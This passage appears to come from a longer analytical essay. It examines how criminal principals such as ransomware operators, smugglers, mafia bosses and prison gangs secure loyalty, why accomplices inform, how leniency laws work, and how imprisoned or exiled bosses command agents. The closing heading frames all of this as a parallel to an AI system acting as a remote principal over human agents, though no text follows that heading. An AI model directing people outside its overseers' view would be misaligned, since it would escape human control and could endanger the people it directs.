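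These affiliates have a high u in the loyalty condition. They lose little by leaving a program, so they have little reason to be loyal, but they also lose less when an operator disappears. They can keep working as long as the operator didn't steal too large a share of their savings.

Surviving ransomware operators compete for affiliates. Infosecurity Magazine's *Qilin Dominates Ransomware Market Amid Growing Cybercrime Consolidation* describes how experienced affiliates moved to Qilin as LockBit, ALPHV and RansomHub collapsed. Trellix reports that LockBit set aside work on a new version of its software to deal with requests from former RansomHub affiliates. Operators try to attract affiliates with larger shares of the ransom and extra services, such as Qilin's legal advice on how to frighten victims.

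Davison (2026), in *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*, reports a record number of victims in the third quarter of 2026. This doesn't support Trellix's 2025 view that distrust made the future of affiliate programs look increasingly bleak. The market did have more brands and a less stable order among them. The ten largest groups accounted for less than half of the activity, compared with 71% in the first quarter, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026).

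However, victim counts are a poor measure of income. Gangs choose what to publish, and Check Point Research notes that victims who paid are likely to be missing from leak sites. A longer list of victims might therefore mean that more companies are refusing to pay. Davison reports that several prominent organizations rejected large demands in the same record quarter.

The known betrayals are also a biased sample. Affiliates who feel cheated may complain in public, while those who receive their promised share have no reason to announce it. Rivals also spread accusations to win recruits. In April 2025, Haise said that many affiliates had told Qilin about LockBit cheating them, but refused to name them or provide evidence. Some of the most successful thefts presumably stay secret, and Azazel's might have too if he had secured his server.

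Security companies then choose which of these stories to publish, and a dramatic feud attracts more potential customers than a year of routine payments would. SOCRadar's article on The Gentlemen ends by advertising its ransomware monitoring service, and Coveware sells help to victims. These commercial interests don't make their findings false, and several companies examined the same leaked chats.

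Complete payment records would show how often operators cheat their affiliates. A leaked LockBit database dated April 29, 2025, might have contained some, but Haise, who was among the first to examine it, said that someone had carefully removed anything interesting about money. He suspected that LockBit was preparing to run off with its affiliates' funds. But he was a competitor of LockBit, and whoever removed the records could equally have been protecting affiliates who had been paid in full.

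## Why do criminals inform on their principals?

A ransomware affiliate who informs on an operator in Russia may gain nothing. An arrested courier is more likely to benefit, because the prosecutor who wants the information can also help shorten the courier's sentence.

Suppose a courier faces 10 years in prison if he stays silent and 4 if he testifies against the smuggler who hired him. He sees a 50% chance of retaliation if he testifies, which would feel as bad to him as 8 years in prison. Testifying saves him 6 years and brings an expected loss equivalent to 4, so he testifies. If the smuggler promises to support his family as long as he stays silent, and he values that support at 2.5 years, the expected loss from testifying rises to 6.5 years and he stays silent.

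Small changes in the numbers can reverse his decision. If witness protection cut the chance of retaliation to 20%, the expected harm from talking would be 1.6 + 2.5 = 4.1 years, and he would talk despite the support. But if the prosecutor had only a 50% chance of convicting him without his help, he would serve 5 years on average for staying silent instead of 10. Talking would then save him only 1 year, and fear of retaliation alone would keep him quiet.

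The same courier had no reason to confess a week before his arrest. If he then put his chance of conviction at 5%, his expected sentence was six months if he stayed silent and 4 years if he took a deal. Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues observe in *Accomplice-Witnesses and Organized Crime* (2009) that members of Italian mafias rarely cooperate before they are under investigation.

People also inform for reasons other than a shorter sentence. The first American mafiosi to testify, such as Joseph Valachi, did so because their associates were threatening to kill them. The Sicilian mafioso Francesco Marino Mannoia began to cooperate in 1989 after his brother was murdered. Calogero Ganci, who took part in the killing of the prosecutor Giovanni Falcone, said he wanted a better future for his children. But Totò Riina and Bernardo Provenzano, who led Sicily's Cosa Nostra, refused every deal despite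 several life sentences. According to Acconcia and colleagues, such bosses said they were protecting their status as "men of honor".

### The race to talk first

An arrested courier also has to guess what his accomplices will do. Suppose the police arrest two couriers and offer each a deal to talk. If both stay silent, the evidence is thin and each can expect 6 years. If only one talks, the other gets 10. A courier who talks gets 4 years plus a risk of retaliation that is as bad as another 4, equivalent to 8 years in total. Silence is therefore better only if the other courier also stays silent. With these numbers, each should talk if he thinks the other is more likely than not to do so.

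In the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner does better by talking, whether or not the other talks. When informers face retaliation, two couriers who trust each other can both do better by keeping quiet. A smuggler therefore benefits if his couriers trust one another, though couriers who have never met have little reason to. A prosecutor benefits from questioning them separately.

A courier who waits to see what the other does takes a risk. A prosecutor who already has one witness might offer to reduce his sentence only from 10 years to 9, and with the risk of retaliation, that is worse than staying silent.

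A later witness can still be valuable if he knows different things or can confirm the first one's account. Salvatore Contorno, a Sicilian mafioso arrested in 1982, refused to help investigators until after Tommaso Buscetta, the mafioso whose sons had disappeared during the mafia war, agreed to talk. Contorno began cooperating in October 1984, and a week later magistrates issued 127 arrest warrants.

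### Shorter sentences in the United States

US federal courts can reduce a defendant's sentence for "substantial assistance" in investigating or prosecuting someone else. Federal sentencing guideline 5K1.1 lets a judge go below the recommended range, and 18 U.S.C. 3553(e) allows a sentence below a minimum set by Congress. Both require a motion from the prosecutor, so a defendant who has told everything still depends on the prosecutor's view of how much it helped. Under the guideline, judges also consider whether the help was truthful and complete, whether it put the defendant or the defendant's family in danger, and whether it was prompt, which gives accomplices a legal reason to race each other to talk.

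The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range* records 5,423 sentence reductions for substantial assistance, or 8.2% of cases, in fiscal year 2025, the latest complete year. The average reduction was 54 months and the median was 37, according to the Commission's *Extent of §5K1.1 Substantial Assistance Departures by Type of Crime*.

| Type of crime | Share of cases with a reduction | Average reduction |
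|---|---|---|
| Bribery and corruption | 28.7% | 28 months (75%) |
| Money laundering | 23.5% | 65 months (65%) |
| Murder | 20.5% | 128 months (53%) |
| Drug trafficking | 19.5% | 64 months (52%) |
| Fraud, theft and embezzlement | 13.8% | 31 months (69%) |
| Firearms | 5.2% | 30 months (56%) |
| Immigration | 0.8% | 15 months (50%) |

The courier's 6-year reduction is close to what real drug traffickers get for helping prosecutors. On average, their sentences were cut by more than 5 years, to nearly 6.

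The overall rate of 8.2% is low partly because immigration cases, in which such deals are rare, made up 38% of the total. Without them the rate was 12.7%. Reductions have also become less common. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *§5K1.1 Substantial Assistance Departure Cases* reports 10,048 in 2008, about 13% of cases, and in 2016 they went to 11.1% of defendants. Some of this decline could come from a change in the mix of crimes, so it doesn't show that offenders have become more loyal.

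The reward a defendant can expect for informing also depends on where the case is heard. In 2025, prosecutors obtained 5K1.1 reductions for 36% of defendants in North Dakota and 0.4% in South Dakota. Such a wide gap between neighboring states probably reflects prosecutors' habits more than differences between the defendants. Some districts may reward informants in ways the 5K1.1 figures don't count, such as reducing the sentence later or dropping charges. The figures also exclude people who informed early enough to avoid being charged, and people whose information the prosecutor judged useless.

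### Protection, pay and public rewards

In January 1991, Italy's Decree-law 8 created a protection program for collaborators of justice and their families, which can include housing and an income. In May, Decree-law 152 reduced the sentences of mafia members who gave useful help, replacing life imprisonment with 12 to 20 years and cutting other terms by a third to a half. A 2001 reform gave collaborators six months to reveal everything they knew and tied their benefits more closely to the value of that information. This made it harder for them to ration information in exchange for favors, but it also made cooperation riskier for minor members, who can't know in advance whether prosecutors will find their knowledge useful.

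The US Witness Security Program, which dates from the Organized Crime Control Act of 1970, relocates threatened witnesses and gives them new identities. West Germany had no comparable program in the 1970s. Karl-Heinz Ruhland, who had testified against the left-wing Baader-Meinhof Group, withdrew his testimony after the state at first failed to protect him.

Payment can persuade people who are not facing prison. US federal law allows the Justice Department to pay for information out of assets it has confiscated from criminals. In the base case of the loyalty condition, the intermediary would lose $104,000 by defecting. Immunity reduces that loss to $59,000. If witness protection then cuts the chance of punishment from 50% to 10%, the loss falls to $19,000. A state that offers immunity and witness protection as well as money can therefore pay far less for betrayal than one that offers only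 money.

Rewards for information about ransomware operators are much larger. In November 2021 the US State Department offered up to $10 million for information identifying or locating the leaders of DarkSide, the group behind that year's attack on the Colonial Pipeline, and up to $5 million for information leading to the arrest of its affiliates. The department later made similar offers for information about Conti, ALPHV and LockBit. It made these offers under the Transnational Organized Crime Rewards Program, which Congress created in 2013.

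An affiliate who saw only a 5% chance of collecting a $10 million reward would still value the offer at $500,000. But an affiliate in Russia may be unable to collect the money safely, and many affiliates know their operator only by a nickname. Even good information may not lead to an arrest if the operator never leaves the country. A reward can still hurt an operator by making him suspicious of everyone who knows his name.

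### The Maxi Trial

The Sicilian mafia trials of the 1960s show how little prosecutors could do without insiders. One judge sent 114 defendants to trial over a mafia war, and the court convicted only ten. In 1969 another court tried 64 men from the town of Corleone. The judge and jury received an anonymous letter threatening to kill them and their families if they convicted anyone, and they acquitted all 64.

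Courts tended to treat mafia killings as separate crimes by separate people until Buscetta testified. Brazil extradited him to Italy in 1984, and he spent 45 days explaining to Falcone how Cosa Nostra worked. He described a single organization under a governing commission, which allowed Falcone to argue that its leaders were responsible for murders committed by others on its behalf.

The Maxi Trial opened in February 1986 in a bunker beside Palermo's Ucciardone prison. Prosecutors had indicted 475 people, 119 of whom were fugitives. In December 1987 the court convicted 338 of them, or 71%, and imposed 19 life sentences and other prison terms totaling 2,665 years. Acconcia and colleagues count 474 defendants and 360 convictions. An appeal court acquitted dozens in 1990, but in January 1992 Italy's highest court upheld the convictions and overturned most of those acquittals.

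The trial is strong evidence that insider testimony is valuable, but weak evidence that leniency encourages it. Buscetta talked seven years before the 1991 laws, after the mafia had killed his relatives and allies, so a reduced sentence was probably not his main motive. He also refused to discuss the mafia's political connections because he thought the state was not ready to hear about them. A 1982 law that made mafia membership a crime also helped prosecutors, as did a new team of magistrates who shared information so that killing one of them would not end the investigation.

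### Did Italy's leniency law work?

*Accomplice Witnesses and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino et al., 2014) models a boss who hires an agent to commit a crime. If the police investigate, the agent can testify against the boss in exchange for a reduced sentence. In the model, some officials are corrupt and acquit anyone who stays silent.

Let S be the agent's full sentence, φ the fraction that leniency removes, and L the harm from retaliation. Let h be the share of officials who are honest, and p the chance that an honest official convicts a silent agent. The last term, θ, is the agent's dread of standing trial, which is also higher if he feels little attachment to the organization. In the 2009 version of the model, he talks if

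θ > (1 − φ − hp)S + L

For the courier, S is 10 years, φ is 0.6 and L is 4 years. If conviction is certain (hp = 1), the right side is −2 and he talks even if he doesn't mind a trial. If 80% of officials are honest and they convict 75% of the time, hp is 0.6 and the right side rises to 2, so he talks only if he dreads the trial at least as much as 2 extra years in prison. Corruption and weak courts therefore make agents less likely to inform on their bosses.

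The drawback of leniency is that an agent who expects a lighter sentence will work for less. Suppose the courier has a 20% chance of being investigated and is certain to be convicted if he stays silent. Leniency cuts his expected loss from 2 years to 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 1.6. If he values a year at $50,000, the smuggler can pay him $20,000 less. But suppose the courier's testimony also raises the smuggler's chance of conviction after an investigation from 10% to 60%. With a 20-year sentence, that adds 0.2 × 0.5 × 20 = 2 expected years, worth $100,000 at the same rate. This is more than the smuggler saves in wages, so the crime becomes less attractive to him. If the state then cut the courier's sentence from 4 years to zero, the smuggler would save another $40,000 in wages and the state would gain nothing, because the courier was already going to talk.

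Acconcia and colleagues conclude that the best policy persuades some agents to inform, but not all. It should be more generous where testimony is especially valuable, courts are weak, or retaliation is severe. If retaliation is bad enough, the state may have to pay informants as well as free them.

They tested the model on Italian data, covering 95 provinces and 26 judicial districts in the 2009 version. Mafia murders fell from 719 in 1991 to 119 in 2007, and fell in each of the four provinces that had the most at the start. The decline was not part of a general fall in crime, since bank and post office robberies, kidnappings for purposes other than extortion, and murders in regions with little mafia activity all rose during the 1990s.

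Prosecutions are a more direct test. Collaborators give their information to prosecutors, not the police, so the law should have increased the number of prosecutions for each crime the police reported. For mafia association, this ratio jumped in 1992 and later reached about 2, while for ordinary criminal associations it stayed near 1. The mafia ratio rose by about 0.12 a year between 1993 and 2005 in the four regions with the strongest mafias, but showed no clear trend elsewhere in Italy.

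The published article concludes that the program appears to have strengthened deterrence and improved prosecution. This is plausible, but the law took effect amid other large changes. The highest court upheld the Maxi Trial convictions in January 1992, the mafia murdered Falcone that May and his colleague Paolo Borsellino two months later, and the state responded with a crackdown that led to Riina's arrest. The clans of Reggio Calabria, one of the four most violent provinces, had also ended their war in 1991. A peaceful mafia can earn as much as a violent one, so fewer murders do not necessarily mean less crime. The provincial prosecution figures begin only in 1993, so they cannot be compared with figures from before the law.

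Acconcia and colleagues also found that more collaborators came forward where courts were more effective, as the model predicts. They measured the agent's chance of escaping conviction by the share of defendants acquitted in mafia trials. Causation could run the other way, since more collaborators should mean better evidence and fewer acquittals.

### Thieves who report thieves

A laboratory experiment can remove some of these confusions, but it also removes much of the danger of informing. In *Criminal Defectors Lead to the Emergence of Cooperation*, D'Orsogna, Kendall and colleagues (2013) ran 16 sessions of a theft game with students at the University of California, Irvine. In each round, a computer paired students at random and gave one the chance to steal from the other, who could report the theft. The chance of conviction equaled the share of all players who had chosen to report. A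 convicted thief repaid the victim and paid a penalty. If the report didn't lead to a conviction, the victim suffered retaliation.

Each student chose one of four strategies before learning which role they would play.

| Strategy | Steals when possible? | Reports thefts? |
|---|---|---|
| Paladin | No | Yes |
| Apathetic | No | No |
| Informant | Yes | Yes |
| Villain | Yes | No |

In the 12 sessions that allowed Informants, play reached or moved toward a state with little theft. In the four that did not, Villains ended up in the majority. In one of those four, the share of students who were Paladins fell from 72% at an early stage to 6% by round 20. Informants kept the reporting rate high while they were still stealing, which made theft risky for everyone. Many then gave up stealing and became Paladins. Removing the Apathetic strategy instead did not have the same harmful effect, so having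 fewer choices does not by itself explain the result.

Honest players were still a minority in some of the 12 successful sessions, but D'Orsogna and colleagues inferred from the high reporting rates that honest players would have become the majority with more rounds. The bigger limitation is that these Informants reported thefts committed against themselves. They did not betray an employer or receive leniency, and nobody had entrusted them with a secret. The experiment supports the idea that a society benefits when criminals are willing to go to the police, but it can't show how large a reward a courier would need to testify against a smuggler.

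### False witnesses

In 1983 Italian police arrested Enzo Tortora, a popular television host, on suspicion of dealing cocaine for the Camorra. The next year Giovanni Melluso, who was serving 16 years for armed robbery, told magistrates that he had delivered cocaine to Tortora. One of the supposed deliveries was around the turn of 1976, when Melluso was in prison in Sicily. Seven other collaborators supported the accusation, and in 1985 a court sentenced Tortora to ten years. Higher courts cleared him, with the final ruling in 1987.

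Informing got Melluso moved from a cell to a police barracks and allowed him visits from his wife, and he prolonged his stay by releasing information gradually. Suppose a prisoner can take 6 years off his sentence by inventing an accusation, but gets no reduction and 5 extra years if someone exposes the lie. With a 30% chance of exposure, lying gains him 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 5 = 2.7 years on average. The chance of exposure would have to exceed about 55% to deter him. A prisoner who knows nothing useful has the most reason to take this gamble, because he can't earn a reduction by telling the truth.

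The usual safeguard is corroboration. Italian courts cannot convict on an accomplice's word alone, and need evidence from an unrelated source, according to Acconcia and colleagues. US federal courts can convict on an accomplice's testimony alone, although some states forbid it. The Tortora case shows why the source must be unrelated. If eight witnesses each had a 10% chance of independently naming the same innocent man, the chance that all eight would name him is one in 100 million, but if seven of them copied the eighth, it is 10%. Several collaborators later said that Melluso and others had pressed them to support the story.

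### The crimes of informants

Corroboration can show that an informant is telling the truth, but it doesn't stop him from committing crimes. James "Whitey" Bulger, a Boston gang leader, informed on his rivals in the Mafia to turn the FBI against them, while he continued to commit murder. His FBI handler protected him and later warned him that he was about to be indicted, which allowed him to flee. In 2013 a jury found that Bulger had taken part in 11 murders.

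Salvatore Gravano, second-in-command of New York's Gambino family, admitted his part in 19 murders but served only about five years in return for testifying against his boss, John Gotti. Juries had acquitted Gotti before, but with Gravano's help, prosecutors secured a life sentence in 1992. Gravano later went back to prison for dealing ecstasy.

The law professor Alexandra Natapoff argues in *Snitching* (2009) that such bargains are routine in American justice and mostly hidden from courts and the public. Police and prosecutors can forgive serious crimes in exchange for information without recording what they gave up. Natapoff adds that poor neighborhoods with many arrests suffer most, because active offenders remain there as informants and residents come to distrust the police and each other.

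Defenders of using informants reply that secret crimes leave few other witnesses. Luciano Violante, a former president of Italy's parliamentary antimafia commission, said that nobody finds information about the mafia among nuns. The lack of other witnesses is a good reason to use informants against a group like Cosa Nostra, whose members the courts had repeatedly failed to convict. It is a weaker reason when the police could get the same evidence from a wiretap or a bank record, and it doesn't justify hiding the terms of an informant's deal from the court.

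Leniency could also weaken deterrence if offenders came to rely on it, and it can make some bribes possible by giving each side a credible threat to report the other. Its direct effect on sentences appears modest in the United States, where reductions for assistance averaged about a year per offender across all 16,212 federal drug traffickers sentenced in 2025. A trafficker can't count on receiving one, and he has to weigh that average year against the risk that an accomplice will earn a reduction by testifying against him.

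## How do leaders in prison or in hiding keep control?

An informer's testimony can put a boss in prison, but some bosses keep giving orders from their cells. Others avoid prison by hiding or moving abroad. Both groups are the closest human parallel to a principal who can't appear in person, because they have to send someone else to visit a courier who has stolen a load.

### Why people outside obey prisoners

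The Mexican Mafia, a prison gang in Southern California, taxes hundreds of street gangs, many of them larger than itself, at 10% to 30% of their revenue. It has perhaps 150 to 300 full members, according to the economist Alex Tabarrok's summary of research on the gang, quoted in Legal Insurrection's *An Odd Case in Governance* (2011).

Skarbek (2011) explains in *Governance and Prison Gangs* that the gang has substantial control over inmates in the Los Angeles county jails, and that drug dealers expect to end up there. A dealer can ignore the gang while he is free, but not after the police arrest him. Lessing (2016), in *Counterproductive punishment*, quotes a sheriff's sergeant who gave the same explanation in testimony. A former drug boss in Rio de Janeiro also told Lessing that whatever people do outside, "on the inside you'll have to answer for it".

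Suppose a dealer owes the gang $12,000 a year. He thinks he has a 40% chance of going to jail that year, where the gang would beat him if he hadn't paid, and he considers the beating as bad as losing $50,000. Refusing to pay then has an expected loss of $20,000, so he pays. If his chance of jail were only 20%, the expected loss would be $10,000 and he would refuse. The gang's threat therefore depends partly on the police finding the dealer and the jail holding him where the gang can reach him.

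Skarbek found that, in return for the tax, the gang also enforces deals, protects property and settles disputes among the Hispanic street gangs that sell drugs. It has a reason to do this well, because the tax brings in more when the dealers prosper. Skarbek's evidence comes from federal indictments and other legal documents, which are more likely to describe gangs that paid than gangs that ignored the demand.

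### How arrests can help a prison gang

If people obey a prison gang because they expect to go to prison, then locking up more people could make the gang stronger. Lessing shows this with a model of recruitment. The following numbers are made up, but the reasoning is Lessing's.

Suppose a young criminal has a 20% chance of going to prison and would pay $100,000 to avoid prison. The gang offers to protect him inside, which would halve the harm, if he carries out an attack that raises his chance of prison to 30%. Accepting would cut his expected harm from $20,000 to $15,000. But it would also raise his chance of losing his criminal income by 10 percentage points, so he accepts only if that income is below $50,000.

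The police then begin arresting more people of every kind, and the risk of arrest rises to 30% for those who refuse the gang's offer and 40% for those who accept. At these risks, accepting cuts the expected harm from $30,000 to $20,000, so the offer appeals to anyone with a criminal income below $100,000. The gang can recruit higher-earning criminals without paying them anything. The crackdown would weaken the gang only if it fell more heavily on people who obeyed it. If their risk had risen to 50% instead, the offer would have appealed only to people with criminal incomes below $25,000.

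In May 2006, the Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC), a prison gang from São Paulo, brought the city to a standstill for days with attacks on police, buses and banks. According to Lessing, the gang recruited young non-members to throw bombs and set fires, probably through an open call, with a promise of help if they went to prison.

Lessing compares three places where prison gangs gained power over the streets: California, São Paulo state and El Salvador. In each, the number of prisoners per 100,000 residents rose from about 100 to more than 400 over roughly two decades, and the gangs first clearly showed their power outside prison when the rate had reached about 350 to 400. Nicaragua's prison population grew more slowly, and no such gang emerged there. But Nicaragua also received fewer gang members deported from the United States, which may also explain the difference. It is also hard to be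 sure that a country has no powerful prison gang, since officials in São Paulo declared the PCC, the gang that gained power there, "a failed and dismantled organization" in 2002.

### Orders from California cells

Skarbek says in *Why We Have Prison Gangs* that smuggled cell phones have nearly removed the difficulty of getting information in and out of prison. A leader still needs someone to carry out the orders he phones in. In a case from Orange County, south of Los Angeles, prosecutors say Johnny Martinez ran the Mexican Mafia's local business from prison through Gregory Muñoz, who was also behind bars. Muñoz used a smuggled phone to reach Charles Coghill, whose job was to fetch guns and round up men.

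In January 2017 Coghill drove three men to the neighborhood of Robert Rios, a drug dealer who had not paid the gang's tax. Defense lawyers said the men went to the wrong house first. When they found Rios, he fought back and they shot him dead. Their orders had been to rob him, and his death meant the gang could no longer collect anything from him. FOX LA's *2 OC Mexican Mafia gang members convicted of murder* reports that a federal jury convicted two of the men. Muñoz and Martinez are due to stand trial in 2027.

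*Indictment Adds Christmas Day Murder to Case Against Mexican Mafia Chief* (2026) describes another alleged mistake. Prosecutors say that in December 2016 gang members broke into a house looking for a man and killed his 60-year-old father instead. The article also reports that Coghill made a deal with prosecutors and testified about the Rios killing, as did Muñoz's former cellmate. When a boss passes an order through several people, each of them can later offer prosecutors testimony about it in exchange for a deal.

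Other bosses had deputies with more authority. Michael Lerma controlled street gangs around Pomona, east of Los Angeles, and his associate Cheryl Perez-Castaneda acted for him on the street. She is serving 12 years for soliciting a murder and taking part in an attempted carjacking, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Four Pomona Gang Members and Mexican Mafia Associates Sentenced to Life*. In June 2020, Lerma had three gang members kill a fellow inmate in a federal jail over unpaid drug debts. He didn't need to phone anyone outside to arrange it, and the threat of being killed in jail keeps dealers on the street paying.

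An April 2026 indictment alleges that Luis Cardenas sent orders from his cell through an encrypted messaging app, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *43 Mexican Mafia Gangsters Arrested on Indictments Alleging Racketeering, Drug Trafficking, Kidnapping*. His alleged deputies outside prison, Jaime Alvarado and Karina Cesena, are accused of arranging kidnappings and attacks on gambling houses that didn't pay. If the charges are true, the app hid what Cardenas wrote, but he still depended on two people whom the police could arrest.

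Fraud may require fewer enforcers. In November 2026, *Arizona Mexican Mafia Member Who Defrauded Victims From Prison Sentenced* (Rossmann, 2026) reported that Robert Lopez had received 12½ years for leading a fraud scheme from his cell. He still had help, since he pleaded guilty to conspiracy as well as fraud.

### The PCC's files

Survivors of a massacre in which police killed 111 prisoners founded the PCC, a Brazilian prison gang, in 1993. By 2018 it had about 29,000 sworn members. Lessing and Denyer Willis (2019), in *Legitimacy in Criminal Governance*, analyzed more than 500 computer files and a notebook that police had seized from two members, a bookkeeper and a "disciplinarian". The records cover about a year of the gang's drug business in São Paulo state, outside the city of São Paulo.

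The gang bought crack at 6,500 reais a kilogram and supplied it to dealers on credit at 8,500. About 500 dealers in 89 municipalities received drugs this way within five months. At those prices, the gang would break even if dealers failed to repay 23.5% of what they owed. Lessing and Denyer Willis estimate that the actual default rate was between 14% and 27%, so the business was probably profitable, but not very.

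Of the 203 punishments recorded in the files, only one, an execution, was violent. A gang member who paid late was suspended for 15 days. A second offense brought a 90-day suspension, with 15 more days to pay, and a third brought expulsion.

Even a 15-day suspension stayed on the member's record. The PCC keeps a standard file on each person, listing nicknames, past punishments and the officials who decided them. A PCC member imprisoned in another state told Lessing that representatives there could look people up. New arrivals were expected to report their own punishments, and most had little reason to lie because the gang could check. This resembles the public version of the dice game in Rome, in which students could see each other's records and cooperated more.

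Lessing and Denyer Willis argue that the system works because members regard it as fair. Other criminals have reason to distrust someone suspended by a careful tribunal, but would learn little about him if an arbitrary boss had suspended him. Other researchers think that members mainly fear punishment. The files can't show which view is right, because a dealer who loses the PCC's protection and then goes to prison may be in serious danger even if nobody records a threat. The PCC controls more than 135 prisons in São Paulo state alone.

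Remote leaders also have to stop people from inventing orders in their name. PCC bookkeepers were told never to record an expulsion without a summary from the central leadership, most of whom were in one prison. The check was incomplete. One man had posed as a member on the street and admitted the truth only after going to prison.

Regional disciplinarians, bookkeepers and messengers carried out the leaders' decisions, apparently without a salary for this. In January 2012 the leadership announced that suspensions for overdue debt would become automatic, so a disciplinarian no longer had to meet each debtor. This saved work but didn't help to catch people who fled. Of 63 people the gang had expelled while they owed it money, 27 had fled their home towns. The leadership also appears to have written off about 500,000 reais, a third of the debt then outstanding.

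The PCC spent about 85,000 reais a month on benefits such as transport for families visiting imprisoned members, more than four times what it spent on phones and couriers. Dealers who expected to go to prison could see that they would lose these benefits if they cheated.

Keeping such detailed files was risky. Prosecutors who probably had the same documents indicted more than 150 people, though they convicted few. The files cover only one region for a short time, and the gang may have recorded some violence in other files. Lessing and Denyer Willis think this unlikely, because the bookkeepers did write down the one execution.

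### Provenzano's notes

Bernardo Provenzano went into hiding in 1963 and led Sicily's Cosa Nostra for much of the period between Totò Riina's arrest in 1993 and his own in 2006. He avoided telephones, which the police could tap, and gave orders through *pizzini*, small typed notes that carriers passed from hand to hand. He replaced many of the names in them with numbers.

The notes were slow. If a note passed through four carriers and each waited two days for a safe moment, a question and its answer would take 16 days. The police could also reach him through any of the carriers. If they had a 10% chance of identifying each of the four, they had a 34% chance of identifying at least one. Using fewer carriers would have been faster and safer, but each would have known more.

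A typed note is easy to forge. The recipient could look for Provenzano's odd spelling and religious phrases, but knowing the man who delivered the note was a better guarantee. Carriers therefore had to be people both sides trusted, which made them hard to replace.

Provenzano's notes had force because local bosses such as Antonino Giuffrè, who commanded the area around Caccamo, carried out the instructions in them. These men could also betray him. Luigi Ilardo, a mafioso from central Sicily who had become an informer, gave the Carabinieri letters from Provenzano and told them about a meeting with him in October 1995. They did not arrest Provenzano, and Ilardo was murdered the next year. When police caught Giuffrè in 2002, he was carrying notes from Provenzano, and he soon began to cooperate.

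Provenzano's authority was also weaker than his reputation suggested. In 2005 two Palermo bosses, Antonino Rotolo and Salvatore Lo Piccolo, disagreed about whether a family exiled after the mafia war of the 1980s could come home. Both wrote to Provenzano, who gave evasive answers. A police bug later recorded Rotolo planning to kill Lo Piccolo. A boss who could meet them in person might have forced them to settle, though Provenzano may have preferred not to choose between them.

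Provenzano's refusal to use a phone protected him for decades, but he still needed clean laundry, and police found him by following the deliveries. Officers watched his wife's house in Corleone and tracked parcels as a few trusted men passed them along to a shepherd's farm outside the town. They arrested him there in April 2006 and found a typewriter and hundreds of notes, which helped investigators identify the people he had been writing to.

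### Cutting a boss off

Italy tries to stop imprisoned bosses from giving orders. Article 41-bis of its prison law allows the justice minister to suspend normal prison rules for members of the mafia and terrorist groups. Parliament extended it to mafia prisoners in 1992, after the murder of the prosecutor Giovanni Falcone, and made it permanent in 2002. A prisoner under these restrictions usually gets one family visit a month, behind glass and under surveillance. Censors read his mail, and he spends his time outside the cell with no more than three other inmates. About 700 to 750 people have been held under Article 41-bis in recent years.

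In 1993 Cosa Nostra set off bombs in Florence, Milan and Rome that killed ten people, and Italian courts found that one aim was to make the state relax the prison regime. Bosses would hardly have taken such a risk if the regime made no difference to them, though they may have hated the isolation itself more than the loss of command.

Riina's case is better evidence that it worked. He remained the formal head of Cosa Nostra's governing commission until he died in prison in November 2017. According to investigators, Palermo's bosses did not meet to rebuild the commission until May 2018, and police arrested the man they chose, Settimo Mineo, that December. It seems that Riina could no longer govern and that nobody dared to replace him. But the commission might also have stopped meeting because so many of its members were in prison or on the run.

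The isolation has not been complete. The brothers Giuseppe and Filippo Graviano both became fathers in 1997, more than three years after their arrest. In 2013, hidden microphones recorded Riina telling another prisoner that he wanted the prosecutor Nino Di Matteo dead. This shows that he could still make threats, but not that he could get an order out. A fair test of the regime would compare how often bosses sent orders before and after their transfer to it, but the police know only about the orders they intercept.

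### Teenagers hired from abroad

Sweden's gang leaders have instead tried commanding people they hardly know. Rawa Majid, the leader of the Foxtrot network, left Sweden in 2018 and has directed it from abroad. Gangs like his advertise shootings and bombings as jobs on messaging apps, and many who respond are teenagers. Kamil (2026), in *Sveriges nye lejemordere går i skole*, reports that Sweden has reduced its shootings but that gangs now order violence from schoolchildren.

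Teenagers are cheap to hire and easy to replace, and Swedish law long set the age of criminal responsibility at 15. Teenage recruits also know little about whoever hired them, often only a username, so they can tell the police less. But a recruit who has never met the leader has no particular reason to be loyal, and may take an advance and disappear.

The leader has even less reason to be honest. If he promises $15,000 each to ten recruits and pays none of them, he saves $150,000. He would lose future recruits only if they heard that he hadn't paid, and recruiters can change usernames. Police say that some recruits never receive their money and that those who try to back out face threats to themselves or their families. Such threats are believable when the gang has friends in the recruit's neighborhood.

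A Danish case shows how much work has to be done locally. B.T.'s *Tilrejsende svensker sagde ja til rockeres bestilling af drab* (2026) describes an 18-year-old Swede who arrived in Copenhagen in September 2024 to shoot any member of the gang Loyal to Familia. Two men connected to the Hells Angels had hired him, and one of them met him on arrival. Over the next two days he received food, a toothbrush, a phone, an electric bicycle, instructions and finally a pistol. A police patrol stopped him before he could shoot anyone. In July 2026 an appeal court upheld his ten-year sentence, and both men have admitted hiring him.

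The clients in that case lived nearby. A leader in another country would have needed someone else to hand over the pistol, and the police can reach such helpers more easily than the leader. Operational Taskforce GRIMM, which Europol set up with Sweden and other countries in April 2025, reported 193 arrests in its first six months. Nearly two thirds of those arrested were recruiters (84) or people who had helped in other ways (40). Another 63 were suspected of carrying out or planning violence, and only 6 of ordering it. These figures may reflect whom the police could find as much as how many people each job requires.

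Swedish courts have also punished people above the teenage attackers. Anders_S (2026), in *Fastställd dom för gängkriminell med koppling till Foxtrot*, reports that a higher court upheld a Foxtrot member's sentence for serious crimes committed in early 2023. Asp (2026), in *Mamma förlorade benen i sprängning*, reports that five people were convicted over a bombing in which a mother lost her legs. One of them, an influencer known for crime content, received a life sentence. The family had no connection to crime, so injuring her gave whoever ordered the attack no advantage over a rival.

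Leaders abroad can sometimes be arrested too. Turkish police arrested Ismail Abdo, the leader of a Foxtrot rival, in July 2025. But an arrest abroad doesn't guarantee extradition. The US Treasury also accused Majid in 2025 of working with the Iranian state, which has little reason to hand him to Sweden.

Pro TV's *Adolescent suedez, condamnat la peste 10 ani de închisoare* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a Swedish court sentenced an 18-year-old to more than ten years for crimes including two attempted murders, all committed over the internet. The case apparently involved no handlers on the ground. He was between 15 and 17 at the time and was active in online networks that coerce young and vulnerable people into producing sexual material or committing violence. He was not running a business and his victims were not hired couriers, but the court held that someone can be guilty of violent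 crimes committed entirely from a distance.

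## Which tools would a remote AI principal lack?

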